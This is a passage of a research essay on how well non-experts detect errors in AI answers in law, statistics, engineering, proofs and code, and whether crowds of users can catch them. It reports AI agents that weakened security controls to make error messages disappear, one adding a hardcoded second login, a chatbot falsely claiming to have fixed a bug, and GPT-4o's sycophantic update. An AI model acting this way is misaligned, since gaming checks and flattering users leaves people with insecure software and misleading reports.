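Suppose that 1,000 AI-assisted briefs contain 100 fake cases and 100 misstated ones. If better models halve the number of fakes and change nothing else, misstated cases rise from half of the errors to two thirds, though their number stays the same. If the number of AI-assisted briefs also doubles, there will be 100 fakes, as before, and 200 misstated cases that somebody still has to notice.

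Tests of AI systems show that subtle errors persist in strong models. The legal AI company Harvey used real court records to build a test in which models wrote briefs. It found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, in addition to making the needless concessions and dropping the arguments listed in Hicks's table of errors. Harvey sells AI to lawyers, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the strengths and weaknesses of such systems. Hicks, who reports the results, works for the project that supplied the records.

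Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, a separate test of legal research by AI agents, found a similar weakness. Every model scored lower on questions that required combining the law of several courts or jurisdictions than on other questions. The drop was 6 to 17 percentage points for individual models and 11 points overall. When an answer follows one court and leaves out another, every case it cites can still be real and correctly quoted, so a lay user could look up all the citations and find nothing wrong.

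These tests measured models at a particular time, so they don't show whether such errors have become more common. Charlotin's database can't show this either, because it records outdated law and misstated cases only when judges mention them, and it has no category for a strong argument that a model left out. The Fifth Circuit's remark is about the cases that courts had noticed, and judges who have learned to look for false quotations will find more of them.

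The evidence therefore better supports the claim that subtle errors make up a larger share of errors than the claim that there are more of them. Their share would rise if fake cases became less common, unless subtle errors fell just as fast. The number of subtle errors may well have grown too, because more people use AI in court, but nobody seems to have counted them. To count them, lawyers would have to take a random sample of filings from, say, 2024 and 2026 and read every case cited in them, including those nobody objected to.

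### "AI blindness"

A litigant who learns that a case doesn't exist needs no legal training to understand the problem. But in National Magazine's *AI blindness in the courtroom*, Justice Steven Hinkley of the Alberta Court of Justice describes self-represented litigants who cannot follow the correction of subtler errors, even when he explains it.

A decade ago, Hinkley started calling some litigants "Google lawyers". They had searched for their problem online, found something that looked like an answer and tried to apply it, sometimes very badly. He respected them for at least trying to find their own way through the law. The litigants he sees now arrive with a complete, confidently worded conclusion from an AI tool. They can't explain how the tool reached it and don't suspect that it may have gone wrong at the first step.

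When Hinkley tries to correct people, they are so sure of the answer that they are waiting for him to agree, not to explain. Even when he gets past that, they often lack the basic legal knowledge to see the flaw. They may have applied the wrong law, or built an argument with a structural flaw that only someone with some training would recognise.

The tenant with the dog could easily end up in this position. Suppose she tells the judge that her landlord's promise changed the contract, and the judge points to a clause that allows changes only in writing. She has read that spoken agreements can be binding, which is often true. To understand why this one may not be, she has to see that parties can agree in advance to limit how their contract can be changed. Otherwise, she may leave convinced that the judge ignored her best argument.

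Of the four abilities, such a litigant lacks understanding as well as suspicion. She is therefore harder to help than the accountant, who could have followed a nurse's explanation of the enzymes. Legal errors probably vary just as much in how much explanation they need, from a single sentence to most of a course in contract law.

Hinkley writes that he has no numbers. His sample is also skewed, because a litigant whose chatbot got the law right looks like one who prepared well. He says people came to court with confidently wrong information long before AI, and attributes the difference to the tools' polish and speed. The Canadian courts that noticed more filings also found litigants more convinced they were right, but Canadian Lawyer calls these observations anecdotal. People also resist unwelcome corrections for reasons unrelated to AI, particularly when they stand to lose their home.

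Researchers could test Hinkley's account by giving people the same wrong legal conclusion, either from a chatbot or from a web page that they had to interpret themselves. They could then explain the error and ask people to apply the correction to a new case. If Hinkley is right, the chatbot group should do worse at applying the correction, and not just be more reluctant to admit the mistake.

Hinkley thinks lawyers can miss the same errors. A lawyer may confirm that a case exists without understanding it or seeing whether it supports the argument. He suggests testing whether the lawyer can explain, in their own words and without the tool, how to get from the problem to the conclusion. Litigants could try this before a hearing. It would expose a conclusion they don't understand, but not an error in reasoning they have learned to repeat fluently.

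### Why winning and losing do not measure detection

Court outcomes seem to offer indirect evidence of whether non-experts detect errors in AI legal advice, since courts record how each case ends. If self-represented litigants began to lose more often as AI use spread, one might infer that they were missing more of its errors.

The outcome of a case is a poor guide to whether a filing's citations are accurate, because it depends on too many other things. A federal court in Alabama found that a self-represented plaintiff, Staley, had cited cases and quotations that don't exist, after the defendants pointed them out. The court imposed no sanction and dismissed the case because the complaint didn't state a valid legal claim, so Staley might well have lost even with accurate citations. Someone with a strong case may also win despite a fake citation, because the judge knows the right precedent.

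AI also changes who goes to court. Suppose that 100 people in a district represent themselves each year and 10 win. Chatbots then make filing easier, so another 50 people bring weaker cases, and one of them wins. The success rate falls from 10% to 7.3%, even though one more person has won and nobody has become worse at spotting errors. The rate could also rise without anyone getting better at checking, if chatbots helped people meet deadlines and set out their facts clearly.

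Even a fair comparison of similar cases would measure the chatbot's overall effect, including the good arguments it supplied. To measure how well litigants detect errors, researchers would have to compare what the chatbot wrote with what the litigant filed. Someone who deletes three fake cases from a draft before filing it has caught three errors, but the court record doesn't show them.

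## Mathematics, engineering and code

Lay users might catch more errors in mathematics, engineering and code than in medicine or law, because a student can repeat a calculation and a programmer can rerun a program, but a patient can't go back and try different advice. So far, the evidence supports this mainly for people who could have done the work themselves.

### A statistics tutor with planted errors

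In 2025, Li and colleagues tested learners under unusually good conditions for checking a chatbot's answers. The researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics it taught. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

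On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Learners who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it. But people who notice a mistake rarely use it in their own work, so the poor results suggest that most of the errors went unnoticed. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not assign people to groups fully at random. The groups may have differed a little from the start, but that would hardly explain a gap of 30 points or more.

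Some learners checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This saves time, since nobody can look up everything, and it works well for someone who knows the subject. Its effect on other people depends on what they believe:

| What the learner believes | When the chatbot is right | When the chatbot is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Accepts the reply | Checks the reply |
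| Nothing yet | Accepts the reply | Accepts the reply |
| The same mistake as the chatbot | Checks the reply | Accepts the reply |

Beginners with no opinion on a topic never notice a conflict, so their d' is zero. The rule works even worse for someone with a misconception. If a survey gives a 95% confidence interval of 169 to 171 cm for people's average height, beginners often think that 95% of people are between 169 and 171 cm tall, but the range only describes the uncertainty about the average. A learner who believes this would accept the same mistake from a chatbot and doubt a correct explanation, much as Kim and colleagues' participants did with Theta. Looking up the correct explanation might at least reveal the learner's own mistake.

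Other learners assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on topics new to them. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors correctly more often, though people who distrust a chatbot may also report more of its correct replies. People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores most among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. Undetected errors also reduced learners' belief in their own ability.

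Li suggests keeping such chatbots out of the first lessons on a topic and introducing them later, for example when students revise for a test. By then students know enough to notice some conflicts.

Much younger pupils did better with easier material. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 primary school pupils in Years 3 to 5 work with Pepper, a humanoid robot that used ChatGPT to answer maths questions. Most pupils could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Those who could do the sum themselves, and so could check the answer without a textbook or search engine, were better at this.

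### When the student makes the same mistake

Doing the problem yourself is normally the best check on a calculation, but it can fail. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe a power engineering course at Georgia Tech, mostly for final-year undergraduates and new graduate students. In spring 2025 they gave 30 students an incorrect solution from OpenAI's o1 model and asked them to find and explain all the errors and correct the solution. The students didn't need to become suspicious on their own, because they had been told to look for errors.

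The problem concerned reactive power, which flows back and forth in a circuit without doing useful work. The load's demand for it varied between −36 and 60 units. Students had to choose the sizes of two components, one permanently connected and one on a switch. The circuit would cancel the reactive power completely at one level of demand with the switch open, and at another with it closed. Students had to choose these two levels to minimize the reactive power left uncancelled in the worst case.

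This is the same problem as placing two ice-cream vans on a 96-metre beach so that nobody has to walk too far. o1 in effect put a van at each end, so a person in the middle would walk 48 metres. With each van a quarter of the way in from its end, the longest walk is 24 metres. In the circuit, the equivalent change raises the worst power factor from about 0.72 to 0.90. Power factor measures how efficiently the source delivers useful power, and 1 is perfect.

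o1 made two other errors. It wrote that the leftover reactive power could reach 60 or 96 units, although its own calculations gave at most 48. It also asserted that nobody could do better with a single fixed capacitor, when the capacitor in the problem was on a switch. Eleven students found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Half of the class then gave a correct or nearly correct solution. The students who failed to correct the errors and those who found none were not all the same people, so someone could be good at one task and poor at the other.

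One student said they had solved the problem before looking at o1's answer, got the same wrong answer and then didn't know what to do. Two matching numerical answers are usually strong evidence that both are right, because unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same number. The evidence is much weaker when a wrong approach is more tempting than the right one, as putting a van at each end seems to be. Talkington and Molzahn had written the problem themselves, so o1 could not have copied the mistake from an old student solution. They think recent models often make logical errors similar to those students make.

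The student could still have tested o1's claim that no better design existed. Moving each van ten metres inwards shortens the longest walk from 48 metres to 38, which disproves the claim without showing what the best design is. Finding a better option is often an easier way to challenge a claim that something is the best possible than repeating the reasoning behind it.

In 2023, Talkington and Molzahn gave an earlier class a similar problem with a solution by GPT-4. The solution contained nearly a dozen significant errors, including a value that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Of the 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors, but 18 failed to give a fully correct solution. The problems and classes differed, so the comparison is rough, but the better model's fewer errors seem to have been harder to find. OpenAI's next model, o3, solved both problems essentially correctly.

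The engineering students in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) detected errors much better than the people who judged GPT-3's medical answers in Shekar and colleagues' study. The 38 students saw GPT-5.1's answers to four multiple-choice questions from standard tests of basic mechanics and electromagnetism. Two answers were wrong, and 36 students rejected one and 34 rejected the other. Four students rejected one of the right answers and 12 rejected the other. Overall, the students rejected 92% of the wrong answers they saw (the hit rate) and 21% of the right ones (the false alarm rate). These pooled rates give a d' of about 2.2, compared with about 0.5 in Shekar and colleagues' study.

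The engineering students had taken courses in at least one of the two subjects, and the questions tested basic ideas, so many could presumably work out the answers themselves. Students who used AI more often did somewhat worse, but this may be because weaker students use AI more. There were only four questions, so the exact figures don't mean much.

Deutsch and Oca also asked GPT-5.1 each test question 100 times. On two mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong option every time, so asking again would not have exposed either error.

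### A proof that two equals one

A reader can accept every step of a proof and still reach a false conclusion, even though a proof seems easier to check than most answers because it lays out its steps. The old puzzle below is an example. The last column gives each line's value when a and b are both 1.

| Line | Reason given | With a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. a = b | Assumption | 1 = 1 |
| 2. a² = ab | Multiply both sides by a | 1 = 1 |
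| 3. a² − b² = ab − b² | Subtract b² from both sides | 0 = 0 |
| 4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) | Factorise both sides | 2 × 0 = 1 × 0 |
| 5. a + b = b | Divide both sides by a − b | 2 = 1 |
| 6. 2b = b | Replace a with b | 2 = 1 |
| 7. 2 = 1 | Divide both sides by b | 2 = 1 |

The first four lines are true. Line 5 divides both sides by a − b, which is zero because a and b are equal, and division by zero is undefined. Cancelling a common factor is so routine that many readers don't ask whether the factor could be zero. They go back to look for an error only because the proof concludes that 2 equals 1.

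The same slip can lead to a believable conclusion. Suppose each branch of a bakery makes a profit of 5x − x² thousand pounds when it sells x thousand cakes a month, because it has to cut its prices to sell more. Last month, two branches made the same profit. The owner asks a chatbot how many cakes they sold between them. It calls their sales x and y and reasons as follows:

1. The profits are equal, so 5x − x² = 5y − y².
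2. Rearranging gives 5x − 5y = x² − y².
3. Factorising gives 5(x − y) = (x + y)(x − y).
4. Dividing both sides by x − y gives 5 = x + y.

The chatbot's conclusion that the branches sold 5,000 cakes altogether does not follow, because line 4 divides by x − y, which is zero whenever the branches sell the same amount. For example, if each branch sold 1,000 cakes, each made £4,000, but together they sold only 2,000. The correct conclusion is that the branches sold either equal amounts or 5,000 cakes in total.

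An answer of 5,000 cakes would not make the owner suspicious. Testing it might even make her more confident, since sales of 1,000 and 4,000 give equal profits and add up to 5,000, as do sales of 2,000 and 3,000. To find the error, she has to try two equal numbers, and if she thought of that, she would probably have questioned line 4 already.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A formal proof checker, such as Lean, removes the need to judge each step by eye. A person or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved. Cancelling a common factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero. Line 1 of the puzzle makes a − b zero, so no such proof exists and the checker rejects line 5, however fluent the explanation. Users have to trust the small core program that does the checking, but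 not whoever wrote the proof.

A lay user can learn from a formal proof checker that a proof is valid without following a line of it. Few other fields offer verification that depends so little on the user's understanding. But the checker only establishes that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, so somebody still has to decide whether that statement matches what people meant.

Suppose the bakery's chatbot writes its argument in Lean. The checker rejects the division by x − y, so the chatbot adds the assumption that the branches sold different amounts, and the proof passes. The theorem is now true, but it no longer answers the owner's question. If she hears only that a computer has verified the figure of 5,000, she will be misled whenever the branches sold equal amounts. The theorem's statement includes the assumption as x ≠ y, but she would have to know how to read those symbols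 and why they matter.

Definitions can also mislead people who do know the symbols. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and because they include no negative numbers, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 by convention. One could therefore easily prove that a shop's stock minus its orders never falls below zero, even if the shop has sold goods it doesn't have. The proof would be correct, but the shopkeeper couldn't use it to rule out overselling. Dividing by zero also gives zero in Lean, which is harmless inside the system but can surprise a reader who expects the result to be undefined.

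Unfinished parts and unproved assumptions in a proof are easier to catch, because Lean can list everything the proof assumes. Judging whether the theorem is the right one takes someone who knows both the subject and the formal language, which is one reason experts still review AI proofs that a checker has accepted.

Even trained people find such statements hard to judge. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which state what must be true at a given point in a program, such as that a list is in order. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. If those figures correspond to a false alarm rate of 26% and a hit rate of 49%, d' is about 0.6. Assertions differ from theorems in Lean, but both require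 the reader to compare a precise statement with what somebody intended. Lay users would presumably do worse than the programmers.

### Code that runs

Most software comes without a formal proof. People run it to see whether it works, and programmers also write tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If a test fails, either the program or the test is wrong. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, because each test checks only one case, just as a false rule fit the bakery owner's sales of 1,000 and 4,000.

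Reading code without running it gives even less protection. In 2024, Kabir and colleagues published a study of ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. More than half of the answers were incorrect, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases, as Deutsch and Oca report. Participants often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human ones because they were clear and sounded professional. Current models write far better code, so that error rate no longer applies. Current coding tools can also run programs and fix crashes before the user sees them, so the remaining errors are more often ones that running the program doesn't reveal.

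When a program crashes, the user knows that something is wrong but may not be able to work out what. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who couldn't understand an error message, while the chatbot claimed to have fixed the error. Another student had an exercise that contained faulty code. After failing several times to solve it, the chatbot said that the code had no faults and the exercise was impossible. A beginner could easily believe this, since exercises do sometimes contain mistakes.

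A wrong data analysis usually doesn't crash, but produces a number or a chart just as a correct one does. Virk and Liu's *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested whether business users could detect flaws in such analyses from plain-language explanations. The researchers told participants to distrust the AI and gave them an incentive to do so, which removed most of the usual reasons for not checking. Users without formal training still often could not reliably detect the errors, according to Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe's *From Prompting to Verification* (2026).

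### Security flaws in working software

Security flaws are especially hard to notice because the software otherwise works as its owner wants. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, studied software made by "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes nearly all of it. They collected 9,041 of these applications with public code, randomly chose 200 that were live online, and audited them with AI agents and human reviewers. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications and rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. A healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information.

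These are some of the flaws they found, with what an owner would probably have seen and what could have exposed each one:

| Flaw | What the owner sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The login never checks the password | Logging in works | Entering a wrong password |
| New parts of a service require a key, but 11 older functions don't | The new parts ask for the key | Using the older functions without a key |
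| The "encryption" of secret access codes is a standard encoding that anyone can reverse | The codes look scrambled | Decoding them with a common tool |
| The agent got round a login error by adding a second login with fixed credentials | The error disappears | Finding the second login in the code |

In the first case, the agent had left a note in the code to add the password check later, and nobody did. Logging in with the correct password would never reveal this, but a lay user could easily discover it by trying a wrong one. Checking the other cases requires knowing that the older functions exist, what real encryption looks like or where to look in the code.

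The last flaw shows how asking for repairs can make an application less secure. When an owner asks the agent to get rid of an error message, the agent may do so by weakening the security control that caused it. The application then seems to work better. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the vulnerabilities to such repairs.

A formal proof could show that a program rejects every wrong password, not just the few that someone tries, but only if somebody first wrote down that a wrong password must never work. Tests also check only the requirements that somebody thought to include, and an AI agent that forgets a requirement when it writes the program may well forget it again when it writes the tests.

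The audit doesn't show how well non-programmers detect these flaws. Deng and colleagues selected applications by how much of the code AI had written, so some of the owners may have been professional programmers. They also didn't audit human-written applications in the same way, so the study can't show that AI made the selected applications less secure.

Other work does distinguish working code from secure code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave AI systems requests modelled on those of non-experts and found that every script they produced was vulnerable. The study notes that users would have had no reason to suspect this.

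Security training doesn't help much if nothing prompts people to use it. In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 61 students two programming tasks with AI-written code that worked but that the researchers had ensured was insecure. Most of the students had completed a security course, but the tasks didn't mention security, and 58 students submitted insecure code on the first task and 60 on the second. Beforehand, 31 students had said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, yet 28 of them submitted insecure code on the first task. The other three were the only students to avoid the flaw on that task. Two of them had asked for a secure method in their request, so they prevented the error rather than detecting it.

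Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals, and found a similar gap between awareness and action. All three groups were about equally likely to agree that AI-written code can look right and hide deeper problems. But about 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, while the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to ask the AI to try again instead of tracking down a fault, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. These findings are self-reported. The differences also seemed to come from practice, since people who spent more hours coding without AI checked more often, whichever group they belonged to.

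People who miss a flaw in AI-written code are not always worse off than if they had written the code themselves. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), developers with and without security experience wrote almost equally secure code when they had no AI help. With Google's Gemini, those without security experience scored higher on average than those with it. The scores measure the finished code, so they don't show whether the inexperienced developers noticed any flaws. Gemini may have given them better code than they could have written. The comparison is different for non-programmers, many of whom would not have put an application online without AI.

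Users can reduce the risk by asking for software that is ready for real use, not just a demonstration. Deng and colleagues found that such requests were among the most effective ways to reduce vulnerabilities, although some vulnerabilities remained. Users can also have another AI agent audit the code, but they must then decide which of its warnings to believe. In Deng and colleagues' audit, AI agents reported 2,125 distinct suspected flaws. The researchers confirmed 1,186 of them after an agent tried to exploit each one and two authors with security expertise reviewed those that remained.

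## What many lay users can detect together

Participants in nearly all of these experiments worked alone when judging AI answers. But popular chatbots have millions of users, so some will notice even an error that most people miss. How reliably users can detect errors together depends on how well each person judges and on whether they all tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

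The best-known argument for trusting a crowd comes from the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. In the version given in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. For an odd number of voters n, it is

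P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

Suppose 101 people vote independently on whether a chatbot's answer is correct, and each has a 55% chance of judging it correctly. On average, about 56 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about one standard deviation below the average, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

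If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, a majority vote of 101 people has about a 16% chance of being right, and adding voters lowers that chance further. People can easily be this bad at hard questions. In Kim and colleagues' pilot study, a majority vote would have been wrong on every question they kept for the Theta experiment.

### Counting reports

Normally, a few chatbot users report a problem with an answer and the rest do nothing. These reports can be useful even when they come from a minority, as long as users flag wrong answers more often than right ones. A developer who counted every silent user as a vote for the answer would hardly ever find an error, because reports almost never come from a majority.

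Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 people one answer each, and 2% of the answers are wrong. Suppose also that users flag 15% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. The 15% is close to the rate at which learners reported errors made by Li and colleagues' statistics tutor.

| | Answers | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,000 | 300 |
| Right | 98,000 | 1,960 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,260 |

Only 13% of the reports are justified, so the developer has to investigate seven or eight to find one error. Another 1,700 errors go unreported.

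The same users detect errors far more reliably together if 100 of them see the same answer. The developer can expect 15 flags if the answer is wrong and two if it is right. If users flag independently, investigating every answer with at least eight flags would catch about 99% of the wrong answers and only about 0.1% of the right ones. About 96% of the answers investigated would be wrong, compared with 13% when each answer had one reader.

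This works only because users flag wrong answers more often than right ones. If they flagged 15% of right answers too, every answer would get about 15 flags per 100 users, and flags from a million users would be no more informative than a flag from one. When Theta gave a bare answer, people even rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, so a developer who investigated the most rejected answers would mostly be looking at correct ones.

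Many people who notice a problem also don't report it. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) describes a tool that explains to Google's programmers why their software failed a test. The programmers gave feedback on about 0.23% of its findings, still roughly twice the median rate. If only one in 100 of the users in the example who thought they saw an error reported it, the 100,000 answers would produce three justified reports and about 20 unjustified ones. It would take 10,000 readers of the same wrong answer, instead of 100, to produce 15 flags.

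### Mistakes that people share

People can make the same mistake without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that secret voting stops voters from influencing one another but doesn't make their errors independent, because they often rely on the same evidence and ways of thinking. Thousands of people could read Google's advice about pancreatic cancer in private and all accept it because they hold the same belief about fatty food.

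Shared mistakes can remove most of the benefit of adding voters, even when the average voter is as accurate as before. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers concern things people understand fairly well, and each person judges these correctly 75% of the time. The other 40% involve a common misconception, and each person judges these correctly only 25% of the time. Average accuracy is still 55%, but a majority of 101 people will be right on almost all of the first group and wrong on almost all of the second. The majority is therefore right 60% of the time, whether there are 101 voters or a million, compared with 84% for 101 independent voters.

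*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. As a crowd grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the probability of a situation in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also estimates how many independent voters a correlated crowd is worth, judging by how much the share of correct votes varies:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the actual number of voters and γ is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. In the misconception example, the correlation is about 0.24, so the 101 people are equivalent to about four independent voters.

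Asking different chatbots doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested AI models on multiple-choice questions, and when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Users who each check an answer with a different chatbot may therefore all see the same wrong answer confirmed, and none of them would report it to the developer.

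### Answers that only one person sees

The crowd of 100 also all had to see the same answer. Chatbots write most answers for one person, whose question may include symptoms or lease details that nobody else shares. Even Google's summaries, which reach many readers, can differ between identical searches.

A developer could instead group reports about similar answers. This should work best when a model keeps making the same error, as GPT-5.1 did on two of Deutsch and Oca's mechanics questions. If thousands of students asked those questions, their reports would accumulate, but advice that is wrong only for one patient's unusual combination of medicines may never get a second report.

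### Lay crowds and the news

News articles suit crowds better because many people can read the same text. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether lay people could judge the accuracy of 207 articles chosen by Facebook's systems, which favoured those that were widely shared or likely to be misleading. The 1,128 American participants each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207.

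The researchers averaged the ratings of groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When participants could see who had published the article, the average ratings of a group of 22 correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average ratings. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The researchers concluded that a small lay crowd can match professionals.

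That comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it was. The 0.62 compares one fact-checker with another, while the 0.66 compares the crowd with the average of all three, and averaging cancels out some of their individual errors. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the three as closely as they agreed with one another would have had a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. So the crowd was probably a little worse than a professional, which is still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article.

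A group of 26 participants had an AUC of 0.86 for telling true articles from the rest, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.5. The AUC was at least 0.90 for articles on which the fact-checkers all agreed, but at most 0.78 for the others. Allen and colleagues point out that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

Political balance probably helped because the two sides' biases could cancel out. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) discusses Ladha's result that a majority can do better when groups tend to make opposite mistakes than when everyone's mistakes are independent. A developer can balance political biases by recruiting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but can't do the same for people who underestimate how much fat patients with pancreatic cancer should eat, because no equally large group overestimates it.

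The researchers also paid the participants and randomly assigned them articles to rate. Allen and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the result would hold if people chose what to rate, as chatbot users do when they report an error. An organised group could then flood the system with false reports.

Another 2021 experiment, *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues), had a less favourable result. About 90 American adults and several professional fact-checkers judged each of 135 popular stories. The most common answer among lay people matched the fact-checkers' most common answer less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds of only politically knowledgeable people reached 64%, and the best machine-learning methods for combining lay answers reached 68%.

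In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021), the team behind this second experiment lists three differences that could explain the results:

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the articles | Mainstream and low-quality | Low-quality only |
| Age of the articles | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What lay people read | Headline and opening sentence | Full article |

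A new chatbot answer is more like the articles in the second experiment, because nobody has had time to check and discuss it. Detecting many AI errors also takes more specialised knowledge than judging a political news story, so a lay crowd may do worse on them than in either experiment.

### What objections add to a model's own corrections

A user can also object during the conversation, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much such objections help. It used two datasets, only one of which contained feedback from real users.

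In the simulated set, an AI model inserted errors into answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. It altered each answer in four ways, which produced 2,000 flawed versions. In one example, the correct answer was a command to delete the accounts of inactive users, and the altered command deleted everyone's. The same model then wrote the "user feedback", knowing exactly which error it had inserted. Two models, one large and one small, tried to improve the flawed answers with and without this feedback. The large one was the model that had inserted the errors, but this time it saw only the question, the flawed answer and any feedback. Its results were:

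| What the feedback told the model | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no feedback) | 86.3% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% |

The large model fixed most of the errors without any feedback, so the paper's title overstates the case. It fixed about a quarter of the rest when told only that its answer was wrong, and about two thirds when told how to fix the error. The small model benefited more from feedback, fixing fewer than half of the errors on its own and about four fifths with full instructions.

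A lay user who suspects an error can often say only that the answer seems wrong, which was the least helpful kind of feedback. The experiment also simulated only justified objections. In the reporting example, by contrast, 87% of the objections concerned correct answers, and a model that changed those answers in response would replace good answers with bad ones. The experiment did not test how often this would happen.

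The second set consisted of 1,000 cases in which real users had objected to a model's answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first had an AI model remove objections that were only about personal preferences, such as one from a user who wanted a vegan recipe but hadn't asked for one. It judged that 47.9% of the objections would apply to anyone asking the same question. With this feedback, the share of cases in which the model resolved the user's objection rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

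These figures show whether the new answer did what the user wanted, not whether the user was right. An AI judge assessed whether each answer did what the user wanted, and its verdicts on a sample of the real cases agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the simulated cases). The study is therefore good evidence that accurate feedback helps models fix errors, but it can't show how often real users give accurate feedback.

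AI judges also often failed to recognise the benefit of feedback. The researchers took cases in which the large model had fixed the problem only with feedback, and asked another AI model which of the two revised answers was better. It preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of simulated cases and 34% of real ones. A developer who relied on such a judge to decide which objections to act on would discard many useful ones.

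### Finding the good reports

An expert's report helps little unless the developer can tell it from the rest. If 101 people vote and each has a 45% chance of being right, replacing one of them with an expert who is always right raises the majority's chance of being right only from about 16% to 18%. Similarly, for 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote could not identify which one.

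In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not identified this problem. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns. It began withdrawing the update three days later, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) calls the release "the wrong call". OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and thinks these probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. More ratings of the same kind would not have corrected this bias.

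Many user reports together can at least alert a developer that something has changed. In August 2025, technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and users began to complain. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests missed the problem. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback.

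Much the same happened in March 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users made it possible to find the faults by sending feedback or posting specific examples that engineers could reproduce. In both cases, people could compare Claude with how well it had worked before. A patient who receives a wrong answer about a drug cannot make that comparison, and if the model has always made that error, complaints will not suddenly rise.

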